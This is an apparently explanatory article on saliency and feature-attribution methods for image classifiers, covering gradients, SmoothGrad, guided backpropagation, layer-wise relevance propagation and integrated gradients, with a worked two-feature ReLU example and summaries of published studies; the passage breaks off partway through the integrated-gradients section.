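# Saliency methods for attributing a neural network's decisions to its input features

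## What a saliency map is and what it is taken to show

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "barbell" or "spaniel". Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the result on. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them until the network labels a large set of example pictures well. Even when the finished network is very accurate, its developers may be unable to explain why it classified a particular picture as a barbell.

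Saliency methods give each component of an input a score meant to show how much it mattered to one of the network's decisions. For images, software usually draws the scores over the picture as a heat map, but the same techniques work on sentences, sensor signals and tables of patient data. One common reason for using them comes from medicine. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) points out that tissue images carry artefacts of image quality and labelling that are unrelated to the disease, and that a network trained on limited data may learn to rely on them. A heat map that highlights an artefact could expose the problem before the tool is used on patients. This works only if the reader understands what the scores measure, which differs a good deal between methods.

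### Features, class scores and gradients

A feature is one component of the input, such as a pixel, a word, or a time step in a signal. The network uses the features to compute a class score, or logit, for every class, which Samek and colleagues treat as the amount of evidence for that class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. A last step can convert the scores into probabilities, but it is often better to explain the raw score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw score to generate images typical of a class, because a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. It also used the raw score for its saliency maps.

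Each feature's gradient is the rate at which the class score changes when that feature changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the gradient for that pixel is 3. Many networks are nonlinear because they use ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define the general task in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Given an input with N features and one output of interest, an attribution method returns N numbers, called attributions, which are the contributions of each feature to that output. Arranged in the shape of the input, the attributions form a map, often with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it. Other authors call them relevance, importance or sensitivity,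 as Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) note in their tutorial *Robust Explainability*. "Saliency map" can refer to any such map. It also has a narrower meaning, which goes back to Simonyan and colleagues, of the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, with the largest value across the colour channels used for colour images.

### Why weights work as attributions in a linear model

Simonyan and colleagues began with a model simple enough to need no explaining. A linear model computes its score as

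S = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wN·xN + b

where each w is a weight and b is a constant. Raising x1 by one unit raises the score by w1, whatever the input happens to be. The gradient is just the list of weights, and the size of a weight ranks its pixel's importance for the class.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) accepts two attributions as natural even for a linear model. One is the feature's weight, which measures how steeply the score responds to the feature. The other is the weight multiplied by the feature's value, which is the amount the feature added to the score. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. An extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the person has put 50,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the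 second, 52,500 dollars of the final capital come from the first and only 10,000 from the second. Which investment matters more depends on whether the question is about an extra dollar or the money already invested.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, favor weight times value because they want attributions to break the prediction into parts. To show what happens when gradients are used for that purpose, they trained a ReLU network on 2,000 simulated cases in which the outcome was X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 plus noise, with X4 either 0 or 1, and then computed gradients for 1,000 test cases. X1, X2 and X4 received a score of about 1 nearly every time. X4 therefore gets about the same score when it is 0, and adds nothing to the outcome, as when it is 1. These scores correctly measure sensitivity but are useless as an account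 of what went into the prediction.

A contribution must also be measured from a reference value. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) writes it as the weight times the difference between the feature's value and the reference value, which reduces to weight times value when the reference is zero. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) concludes that sensitivity scores and contribution scores capture different things and that researchers should not rank them against each other.

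### What changes in a nonlinear network

A deep network has no single list of weights that links pixels to the class score. Simonyan and colleagues therefore replaced the network with its best linear approximation around a given picture (the first-order Taylor expansion) and used the weights of that approximation, which are the gradient. The approximation holds near the picture, but the gradient does not show how far from the picture it continues to hold.

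A network small enough to work by hand shows the trouble. It has two features, x1 and x2, three hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h3 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 − h2 + 2·h3

For the input (2, 1), the hidden units have the values 3, 1 and 0, so the output is 3 − 1 + 0 = 2. The table lists this input and a few others.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
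| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

When both features are positive and x1 is larger than x2, h3 is zero and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. When x2 is larger than x1, h2 is zero, h3 is positive, and y = 3·x2 − x1. So the network is two linear models joined along the line x1 = x2, and the gradient jumps from (0, 2) to (−1, 3) when an input crosses it.

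Real networks have far more such joins. According to Samek and colleagues, the number of jumps in the gradient can grow exponentially with the number of layers in the worst case. They fed successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to VGG-16, an image network, and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score did. An explanation built directly on that gradient is noisy as a result.

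### Three readings of a bright patch

A reader can take a bright patch on a heat map to mean that the output is sensitive to that feature, so that a small change there would change the score. The reader can also take it to mean that the feature contributed a certain share of the output, or that the network has learned to rely on the feature. The hospital wants to know about reliance, because it would carry over to the next patient. Researchers seldom say which reading they intend. In *Position*, which likens explainable machine learning to applied statistics, Bordt et al. (2025) complain that the literature scarcely discusses how explanations relate to the questions people have.

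All of these differ for the small network at the input (2, 1). Since y = 2·x2 in this region, the sensitivity, measured by the gradient, is 0 for x1 and 2 for x2, so a saliency map in the narrow sense leaves x1 completely dark.

Contribution gives x1 a different score. If x1 drops to zero while x2 stays at 1, the output rises from 2 to 3, so x1 was holding the output down and its score is −1. This score depends on the choice of zero as the point of comparison. If x1 drops to 1 instead, the output stays at 2 and the contribution of x1 is zero. The scores of individual features also need not add up to their joint effect. Setting x2 alone to zero takes the output from 2 to 0, for a score of 2. The two scores therefore add up to 1, although setting both features to zero together lowers the output by 2. The "share" of x1 is undefined until someone decides what counts as the absence of a feature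 and how to divide an effect that two features have jointly. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the general point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, that every attribution method rests on assumptions and that a heat map means little unless they are stated.

The input x1 feeds into every hidden unit, and its gradient at (2, 1) is zero only because its effects through h1 and h2 cancel exactly. The dark spot therefore doesn't show that the network ignores x1. At (1, 2), each unit of x1 lowers the output by one. Every method will also produce a map for this network, even though a person chose its weights and it has learned nothing. Evidence that a trained network learned to rely on a feature therefore has to show that the scores depend on the training.

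Koenen and Wright think that confusion over these readings accounts for much of the disagreement between methods. They argue that when two maps of the same decision conflict, it is usually mainly because the methods measure effects in different ways, and less because one method is better than the other. The small network supports this, since 0 and −1 are both correct scores for x1, but as answers to different questions.

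### One decision and the whole model

A saliency map is a local explanation, which concerns one decision about one input, while a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds. Their generated images show what raises the score for a class in general, while each of their saliency maps applies to a single photograph. Samek and colleagues observe that a prototype of the class is of little use for working out which features counted for or against a given case, especially a borderline one. A single map is likewise of little use for understanding the whole model, as we saw with x1. A developer who wants to do that needs maps for many inputs and some argument that those inputs are representative.

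The use of gradients to explain individual decisions predates the current generation of networks. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defined an explanation vector as the gradient of a classifier's class probability at the input being explained. Large entries in this vector mark the features that would influence the label.

Technical papers use the terms "local" and "global" inconsistently. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity scores "local" and contribution scores "global", even though both explain a single decision. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* uses the terms in the opposite way for linear models, where the weights alone are the global attribution and weight times value is the local one.

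### Faithful and plausible explanations

How sensible a saliency map looks does not establish whether it is right about the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real grounds.

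Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it. A person who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so a viewer's approval can only measure plausibility. What people find convincing is still worth studying, and Jeyakumar and colleagues (2020) asked people directly in a user study. Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to studies of how well people perform with explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with it because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

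This distinction already arose with the earliest saliency maps. Simonyan and colleagues noted that a large gradient marks the pixels that need the least change to affect the score most, and wrote that such pixels can be expected to lie on the object. They tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, using colour segmentation to expand each map into a box around the object. The top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which is respectable for a network trained without any boxes. But a map does well on this test if it highlights the area where a person would point. If the network had recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would have scored badly.

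Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which it departs from the model. They ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of rejecting it because of a single counterexample. They also point out that heat maps assume different parts of the input contribute independently of one another. The small network violates this assumption at (2, 1), where the effect of removing x1 depends on whether x2 is still there.

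### How widely people use these methods

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed the topics of explainability research for *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML that urges the field to put foundations before new methods. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from the 2023 and 2024 rounds of three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (their breakdown also lists ICLR 2025). Feature attribution or saliency maps were a main topic of 18% of the papers, third after concept-based explanations at 31% and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, at 19%. A paper could count under several headings. The 18% is an average of rates that range from 11% at NeurIPS 2024 to 25% at ICML 2024. The researchers checked the language model on only 25 randomly chosen questions,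 and agreed with its answers on 88% of them.

The share was much higher among people who use explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners and excluded nine who worked only with models simple enough to read directly. Of the remaining 34, 24 (70.6%) had used feature attribution in a recent project. This figure is at best a rough indication, because the respondents were few and mostly academics, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to reply.

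The 24 users of feature attribution named 16 techniques. In the group of 34, about half had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Five had not checked their explanations but expected them to be correct, because the explanations agreed with what they already believed.

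## Maps made by passing a signal back through the network

The saliency maps that take the least computation reuse a calculation that neural networks already need for training. To adjust the weights, the training software calculates how the error changes with each one. It does this by backpropagation, which starts at the output and moves back through the layers, multiplying by the weight of each connection it crosses. If the software starts from a class score instead of the error and continues to the input, it obtains the gradient for every pixel at once. Simonyan and colleagues needed only one backward pass per map.

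Several later methods alter the signal during the backward pass, usually at the ReLUs. Others average the results of many passes or multiply the result by the input. These modifications often take only a few lines of code, but they change what the scores mean.

### The plain gradient

At the input (2, 1), the small network's three ReLUs receive 3, 1 and −1, so h1 and h2 are on and h3 is off. The backward pass begins with a signal of 1 at the output. Since y = h1 − h2 + 2·h3, the hidden units receive signals of 1, −1 and 2. A ReLU that is on copies small changes in its input to its output, so h1 and h2 pass their signals back unchanged. h3 blocks its signal because a ReLU that is off doesn't respond to small changes, so the signals become 1, −1 and 0.

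Both features have a weight of 1 in h1. In h2, x1 has a weight of 1 and x2 has a weight of −1. Passing the signal back through these weights gives 1 − 1 = 0 for x1 and 1 + 1 = 2 for x2. The signed gradient is therefore (0, 2), which matches the formula y = 2·x2 for this region.

The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues discards the sign. For a pixel with three colour channels c, the score is

M = max over c of |∂S/∂x_c|

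where S is the class score. They computed ten of these maps for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each picture and averaged them. At (2, 1) the absolute value makes no difference. At (1, 2) it turns the gradient (−1, 3) into (1, 3), and a reader can no longer see that x1 lowers the output. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison of methods for this reason.

Whether the gradient's sign is useful depends on the images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that the handwritten digits in MNIST are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the digit. On ImageNet photographs, they got clearer maps from absolute values. They suggest that this is because the direction of the effect depends on the scene. For example, a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient, and a white ball on a dark background a positive one. They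 also cap the highest scores at about the 99th percentile before drawing a map. Without the cap, a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black.

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* uses gradients of the class probability, called explanation vectors, to explain the decisions of any kind of classifier. Its examples include a nearest-neighbour classifier for iris flowers and a support vector machine that tells handwritten twos from eights. Most later work on neural networks used the gradient of the class score instead, which has a drawback related to the softmax, described at the end of this section's mathematics.

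### Three rules at a ReLU

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) use a deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, to see what activates a unit deep inside an image network. The DeconvNet runs the layers in reverse. To inspect one unit, they set all the other activations in its layer to zero and send the unit's activation back towards the pixels. At each layer, the DeconvNet first reverses the pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Zeiler and Fergus record the position of each maximum in what they call switches, and the DeconvNet returns the signal to that position. It then applies a ReLU and passes the signal through flipped copies of the layer's filters. They include the ReLU because the network's feature maps are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of one shouldn't be negative either.

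Zeiler and Fergus used these reconstructions to find faults in a leading image network, whose early layers covered medium-sized detail poorly and contained artefacts. They made the first filters smaller and moved them across the image in shorter steps, and the classifier became more accurate. The photographs that activated one unit most strongly seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

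The DeconvNet computes nearly the same thing as a gradient. Simonyan and colleagues compared the two layer by layer and found that the flipped filters and the switches do exactly what backpropagation does, and that only the ReLUs differ. Backpropagation blocks the signal where the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass, whereas the DeconvNet blocks it where the signal itself is negative. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes backpropagation as using information from the layers below and the DeconvNet as using information from the layers above.

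Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules in guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal at a ReLU if either the ReLU's input or the signal is negative. In the table, z is the ReLU's input on the forward pass and r is the signal that reaches it from above. At (2, 1), z is 3, 1 and −1 for the three hidden units, and r is 1, −1 and 2.

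| Method | Passes r on if | h1 | h2 | h3 | Scores (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | (0, 2) |
| DeconvNet | r > 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | (−1, 3) |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and r > 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |

The DeconvNet drops the signal at h2, which is on, and keeps the signal at h3, which is off and adds nothing to the output. Its score of −1 for x1 is wrong near (2, 1), though it would be correct on the other side of the line x1 = x2, where h3 is on. The DeconvNet gives (−1, 3) for every input to this network because its rule doesn't depend on the input. (Starting from the output's value of 2 instead of 1, as Zeiler and Fergus do, only doubles both scores.) In an image network, a DeconvNet map depends on the particular picture through the switches.

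Springenberg and colleagues ran into this problem because they had built image networks without max-pooling, and so without switches. The DeconvNet failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of these networks. They argue that a high-level unit responds to many different patterns, so no single image can represent it and the reconstruction has to use information from the input. Guided backpropagation gets this information from the record of which ReLUs were on. To compare the methods more fairly, they added max-pooling after training to supply the switches, and also tried a network that had used max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation gave cleaner pictures each time, although they judged this by eye.

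At (2, 1), however, guided backpropagation gives x1 the same score as x2, even though x1 has no local effect on the output. Raising x1 raises h1, which increases the output, but it also raises h2, which lowers the output by the same amount. The guided rule discards the signal through h2 because it is negative, leaving only the gradient of h1. Springenberg and colleagues say that their method computes an "imputed" version of the gradient rather than a true one.

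*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, explains that a pixel stands out in its maps only if some path connects it to the output through active units, with positive derivatives at every step. Such a map shows evidence for the class and leaves out most of the evidence against it. That may be what a reader wants, but it doesn't measure how the output responds to the pixel.

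The scores also depend on how the network computes its output. The difference h3 − h2 always equals x2 − x1, so another way to write the small network is

y = h1 + h3 + (x2 − x1)

with the bracket as a direct connection from the input to the output. This version gives the same output for every input, and its gradient at (2, 1) is still (0, 2). But it has no unit h2 whose negative signal the guided rule could block, and guided backpropagation now gives (0, 2) instead of (1, 1). Nielsen and colleagues list implementation invariance among the requirements for an attribution method, meaning that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same scores. Guided backpropagation fails the requirement here.

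Guided backpropagation is popular because of how its maps look. Smilkov and colleagues found them the sharpest of the four kinds they compared, though prone to failure, especially on images with a uniform background. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) found them only slightly sharper than plain gradients on ResNet34, an image network. Sharpness is a poor guide to what a network has learned, since researchers have found that guided backpropagation maps can stay much the same when the network's learned weights are scrambled.

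### Why gradients look noisy, and what averaging changes

The raw gradient of a large image network usually looks like speckle, with bright pixels only loosely clustered on the object. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over very short distances, so their value at any one point is largely accidental. They also considered that the scattered pixels may really be central to the decision, or that the gradient may miss important features because the score has saturated, meaning it has levelled off and no longer responds to small changes.

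In one experiment, researchers added very faint noise to a photograph and moved in small steps from the original to the noisy copy. A person can't tell the two apart, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed significantly relative to the largest entry in the gradient. Ordinary training doesn't force the derivatives to vary smoothly, and in a ReLU network they jump where units switch on or off.

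Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise_i)

Here M is the map from a single backward pass, n is the number of copies, and each noise_i comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. As n grows, the average of the signed gradients approaches the gradient of a blurred class score, whose value at each point is the average score around that point.

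For the small network, suppthe noise has σ = 0.5 for both features. The difference x1 − x2 is 1 at the input (2, 1), and the noise gives it a standard deviation of about 0.71. About 7.9% of the noisy copies land on the other side of the line x1 = x2, where the gradient is (−1, 3). The rest have the gradient (0, 2), so the average gradient is about (−0.08, 2.08). The score for x1 is slightly negative because increasing x1 lowers the output in a region that the noise sometimes reaches.

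SmoothGrad averages the gradient over a neighbourhood of the input, while the plain gradient is taken at a single point, so the difference between their scores isn't an error. The user sets the size of the neighbourhood by choosing σ. With σ = 0.1, almost no copies cross the line and the result is (0, 2) again. With σ = 1, it is about (−0.26, 2.22). The result also depends on the number of copies. With 50 copies at σ = 0.5, about four will cross the line, and the score for x1 will typically differ by about 0.04 from one run to the next.

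Smilkov and colleagues chose these settings by looking at the maps. For Inception v3, an image network, they found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values reduced the speckle while keeping the structure of the image, though the best level varied between images. Going beyond 50 copies made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, they found that SmoothGrad consistently gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient or integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path. For pictures with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they also subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other. SmoothGrad separated the objects best and guided backpropagation worst.

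Smilkov and colleagues considered a map coherent if, for example, its highlights fell on the object and not on the background. Jacovi and Goldberg would call this plausibility, and if a network relies on the background, its map ought to fail the test. Smilkov and colleagues called their explanation of the noise in the maps a conjecture, and acknowledged that SmoothGrad might sharpen maps for some other reason, such as the added noise affecting different textures differently.

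They also found that adding noise to the training images makes a network's maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gives the cleanest maps. Training with noise produces a different network, which may have smoother derivatives, whereas SmoothGrad leaves the network alone and changes only how its gradients are summarized.

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) divides the remedies for noisy gradients into those that add noise and those that alter backpropagation, and presents a theory of why adding noise works. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that SmoothGrad's noise can push pixel values outside their valid range. A pixel that is already as bright as possible exceeds the range in half of the noisy copies. The network's gradients at these invalid images enter the average and add noise of their own. *AdaptGrad* measures this noise by the probability of sampling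 outside the range, finds it in almost every SmoothGrad map, and puts its share as high as 12.62%.

### Multiplying the gradient by the input

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's signed gradient by the feature's value:

score of x_i = x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

According to Ancona and colleagues, the inventors of gradient times input proposed it to make maps sharper. It is also the natural extension of weight times value in a linear model. At (2, 1) it gives (2·0, 1·2) = (0, 2), which matches the gradient only because x2 is 1. At (1, 2) the gradient is (−1, 3) and gradient times input is (−1, 6). The scores add up to the network's output at both points, 2 at (2, 1) and 5 at (1, 2), because the small network has no constant terms. If h1 were ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1), the output at (2, 1) would be 3, but the scores would still add up to 2.

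When the gradient is multiplied by the input, some of the map's sharpness comes from the picture itself. Smilkov and colleagues note that a black and white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none there. Nielsen and colleagues describe the multiplication as a filter that doesn't depend on the model.

Gradient times input always gives a score of zero to a feature whose value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues observe that if zero stands for black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background. The same thing happens in the small network at (0, 1), where the gradient is (−1, 3). Raising x1 would lower the output, but x1 gets a score of zero. Which pixels disappear depends on how the developers encode the images. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images with the average subtracted, so zero means an average colour rather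 than black.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes back shares of the output instead of derivatives. It starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions. Those units divide their shares in the same way, until the shares reach the input. Samek and colleagues compare the procedure to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits because of its conservation rule, which requires that all the relevance flowing into a unit flow out again.

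Let a_j be the activation of unit j, let w_jk be the weight of its connection to unit k in the layer above, and let z_k be the sum inside unit k, including any constant. The relevance R_j of unit j is then

R_j = Σ over k of [a_j·w_jk / (z_k + ε·sign(z_k))] · R_k

The fraction is unit j's share of the sum inside unit k, apart from the small number ε in the denominator. When the contributions to a unit nearly cancel, z_k is close to zero and dividing by it becomes unstable, so ε is there to keep the denominator away from zero.

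For the small network at (2, 1), with ε near zero, LRP starts with a relevance of 2 at the output. The hidden units contributed 3, −1 and 0 to that output, so those are their relevances. In h1, x1 contributed 2 and x2 contributed 1 to the sum of 3, so they receive 2 and 1. In h2, x1 contributed 2 and x2 contributed −1 to the sum of 1. The relevance of h2 is −1, so x1 receives −2 and x2 receives 1. The final scores are 2 − 2 = 0 for x1 and 1 + 1 = 2 for x2. The relevances in each layer add up to the output of 2.

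Samek and colleagues state that conservation holds exactly when the network has no constants. If h1 were ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1), its relevance would be 4, and x1 and x2 would still receive 2 and 1 from it. The remaining 1 would stay with the constant.

The ε term prevents division by zero. Nielsen and colleagues explain that it also absorbs relevance where the contributions to a unit are weak or contradict each other, so a large ε leaves only the strongest factors and a sparser map. With ε = 1, the small network's scores at (2, 1) become about (0.33, 0.83), which add up to 1.17 instead of 2. The score for x1 was zero because +2 through h1 cancelled −2 through h2. The larger ε shrinks the flow through h2 more, because the sum inside h2 is smaller, so x1 now gets a positive score even though it has no local effect.

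Practitioners can use different rules in different layers. One rule, LRP-γ, increases the positive weights by a fraction γ before computing the shares, and Samek and colleagues recommend it for the lower layers of image networks. With γ = 0.5 between the input and the hidden units, and the basic rule above them, the scores at (2, 1) are (0.5, 1.5). These add up to 2, so conservation holds, but x1 again gets a positive score because the rule gives more weight to positive contributions. Samek and colleagues say this resembles the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. They also describe LRP-γ as a smoothed gradient that needs only one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs many. In their measurements, computing an LRP map takes about three times as long as one forward pass.

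Conservation alone therefore doesn't determine the scores. Both (0, 2) and (0.5, 1.5) add up to the full output, and the choice between them depends on which rule for dividing it one considers fair.

### When LRP and gradient times input agree

The table gives the scores from all of these methods at (2, 1) and at (1, 2), on the other side of the join.

| Method | Scores at (2, 1) | Scores at (1, 2) |
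|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2) | (−1, 3) |
| DeconvNet | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | (−0.08, 2.08) | (−0.92, 2.92) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 2) | (−1, 6) |
| LRP, ε near zero | (0, 2) | (−1, 6) |

The gradient, the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation give the same result at (1, 2). The only hidden unit with a negative signal, h2, is also off there, so all three rules block the same unit. Agreement on one example is therefore weak evidence that these methods measure the same thing.

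LRP and gradient times input agree at both inputs because the two methods are closely related. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with the ε rule equals the input multiplied by a modified gradient. At each nonlinear unit, the modified gradient replaces the slope of the unit's function f at its input z with the ratio f(z)/z. This ratio appears because a unit's relevance contains its output f(z) as a factor, and LRP divides by the sum z when it distributes the relevance to the layer below. Each share therefore contains the weight, the activation below and the ratio. Repeating this step layer by layer gives the chain rule for gradients, with the ratio in place of the slope.

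For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 if z is positive, since f(z) = z, and both 0 if z is negative. So in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues credit two papers from 2016 with proving this earlier. Their proof assumes that ε is small enough to neglect and that the denominator includes the unit's constant, which can therefore absorb some of the relevance. With ε = 1, the two methods give different scores, as in the small network.

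The two methods also give different results for other kinds of unit. For a tanh unit with an input of 2, the slope is about 0.07 and the ratio of output to input is about 0.48, so LRP passes on nearly seven times as much. The ratio is arguably the better measure here, because it equals the average slope between 0 and 2 and so includes the steeper part of the curve. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so its ratio becomes very large for inputs near zero. With an input of 0.01, its slope is 0.25 but its ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid units, and suspect that these large ratios concentrate the scores on a few features.

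Because of this equivalence, anyone who can compute gradients can compute this form of LRP by replacing the slope at each nonlinear unit, which Ancona and colleagues do in five lines of code. But in a ReLU network, LRP with a small ε also inherits the noise of the gradient, and agreement between it and gradient times input doesn't confirm either method. The equivalence doesn't carry over to networks that multiply signals together, such as the transformers behind current language models. LRP needs further rules for these networks.

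### Gradients that the predictions do not determine

All of these methods usually start from a class score. The network's predicted probabilities come from the scores through the softmax function,

p_i = exp(S_i) / Σ over j of exp(S_j)

which depends only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities as they were. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that the added amount can itself depend on the input. If g(x) is any function of the input and every score S_i becomes S_i + g(x), the probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of every score changes by the gradient of g. By choosing g, one can give the gradients almost any appearance.

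Suppose that y is the small network's score for class A and that class B always has a score of 0. At (2, 1) the scores are 2 and 0, and the probability of A is about 88%. Adding 5·x1 to both scores makes them 12 and 10 but leaves the probability unchanged. The gradient of A's score, however, changes from (0, 2) to (5, 2), so x1 goes from dark to the brightest feature on a saliency map. Gradient times input changes from (0, 2) to (10, 2), and SmoothGrad shifts in the same way as the gradient.

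The altered gradient still correctly describes the altered score, but Srinivas and Fleuret question whether explaining the score also explains the decision. Training optimizes the network's probabilities, so it doesn't directly constrain the part of the scores that all the classes share. They conclude that the gradient of a single class score may contain little information about how the network tells classes apart.

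This makes it puzzling that gradients look sensible in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the class scores also act as a hidden model of the data. If so, a higher score for "spaniel" means the image is more typical of spaniel pictures, and the gradient shows which changes would make it even more typical. A map could then highlight the dog because the network has learned what spaniel pictures look like, whether or not those pixels distinguish spaniels from other breeds.

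They tested the idea with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. During training they added a term, from a technique called score matching, that pulls the hidden model closer to the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and did better as explanations, while pushing the hidden model away from the data had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%, although it fell less with other settings. The experiment supports the idea that gradients reflect the hidden model. They only conjecture that ordinary training brings the hidden model close to the data by accident, which would explain why standard networks have sensible gradients.

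One way to avoid the problem is to explain a quantity that the probabilities determine. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* used the gradient of the class probability, which is unaffected by g. In the two-class example, it is about (0, 0.21) before and after the change. Simonyan and colleagues avoided the probability for their class images because it also depends on the scores of rival classes. This is less of a drawback when explaining a decision between classes, since the decision depends on those scores too. Another option is to use the difference between two class scores, which shows what favours one class over a named alternative. The added function cancels in the subtraction, so the gradient of A's score minus B's is (0, 2) in both versions of the network.

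## Scores measured against a baseline: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values

A gradient describes how the class score behaves at the input itself, and by then a feature may already have had its whole effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one feature and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1 because the ReLU is off. At x = 2 the output has saturated, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad barely helps here. With σ = 0.5, only about 2.3% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.02.

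Switching features off one at a time can fail as well. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so neither seems to matter.

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values deal with saturation by comparing the input with a baseline, a second input that represents the absence of features. They divide the difference between the network's outputs on the two inputs among the features. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the difference is 1, and all three methods attribute all of it to x.

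### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from the baseline x' to the input x and average the gradient along it. The score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂F(x' + α·(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

where F is the output and α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. In practice, the software creates m evenly spaced inputs along the line, computes the gradient at each, averages the results and multiplies by how far the feature moved.

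In the saturation example, x moves from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The sum only approximates this score, giving 0.8 with five steps and 0.96 with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, and to use more steps if they don't.

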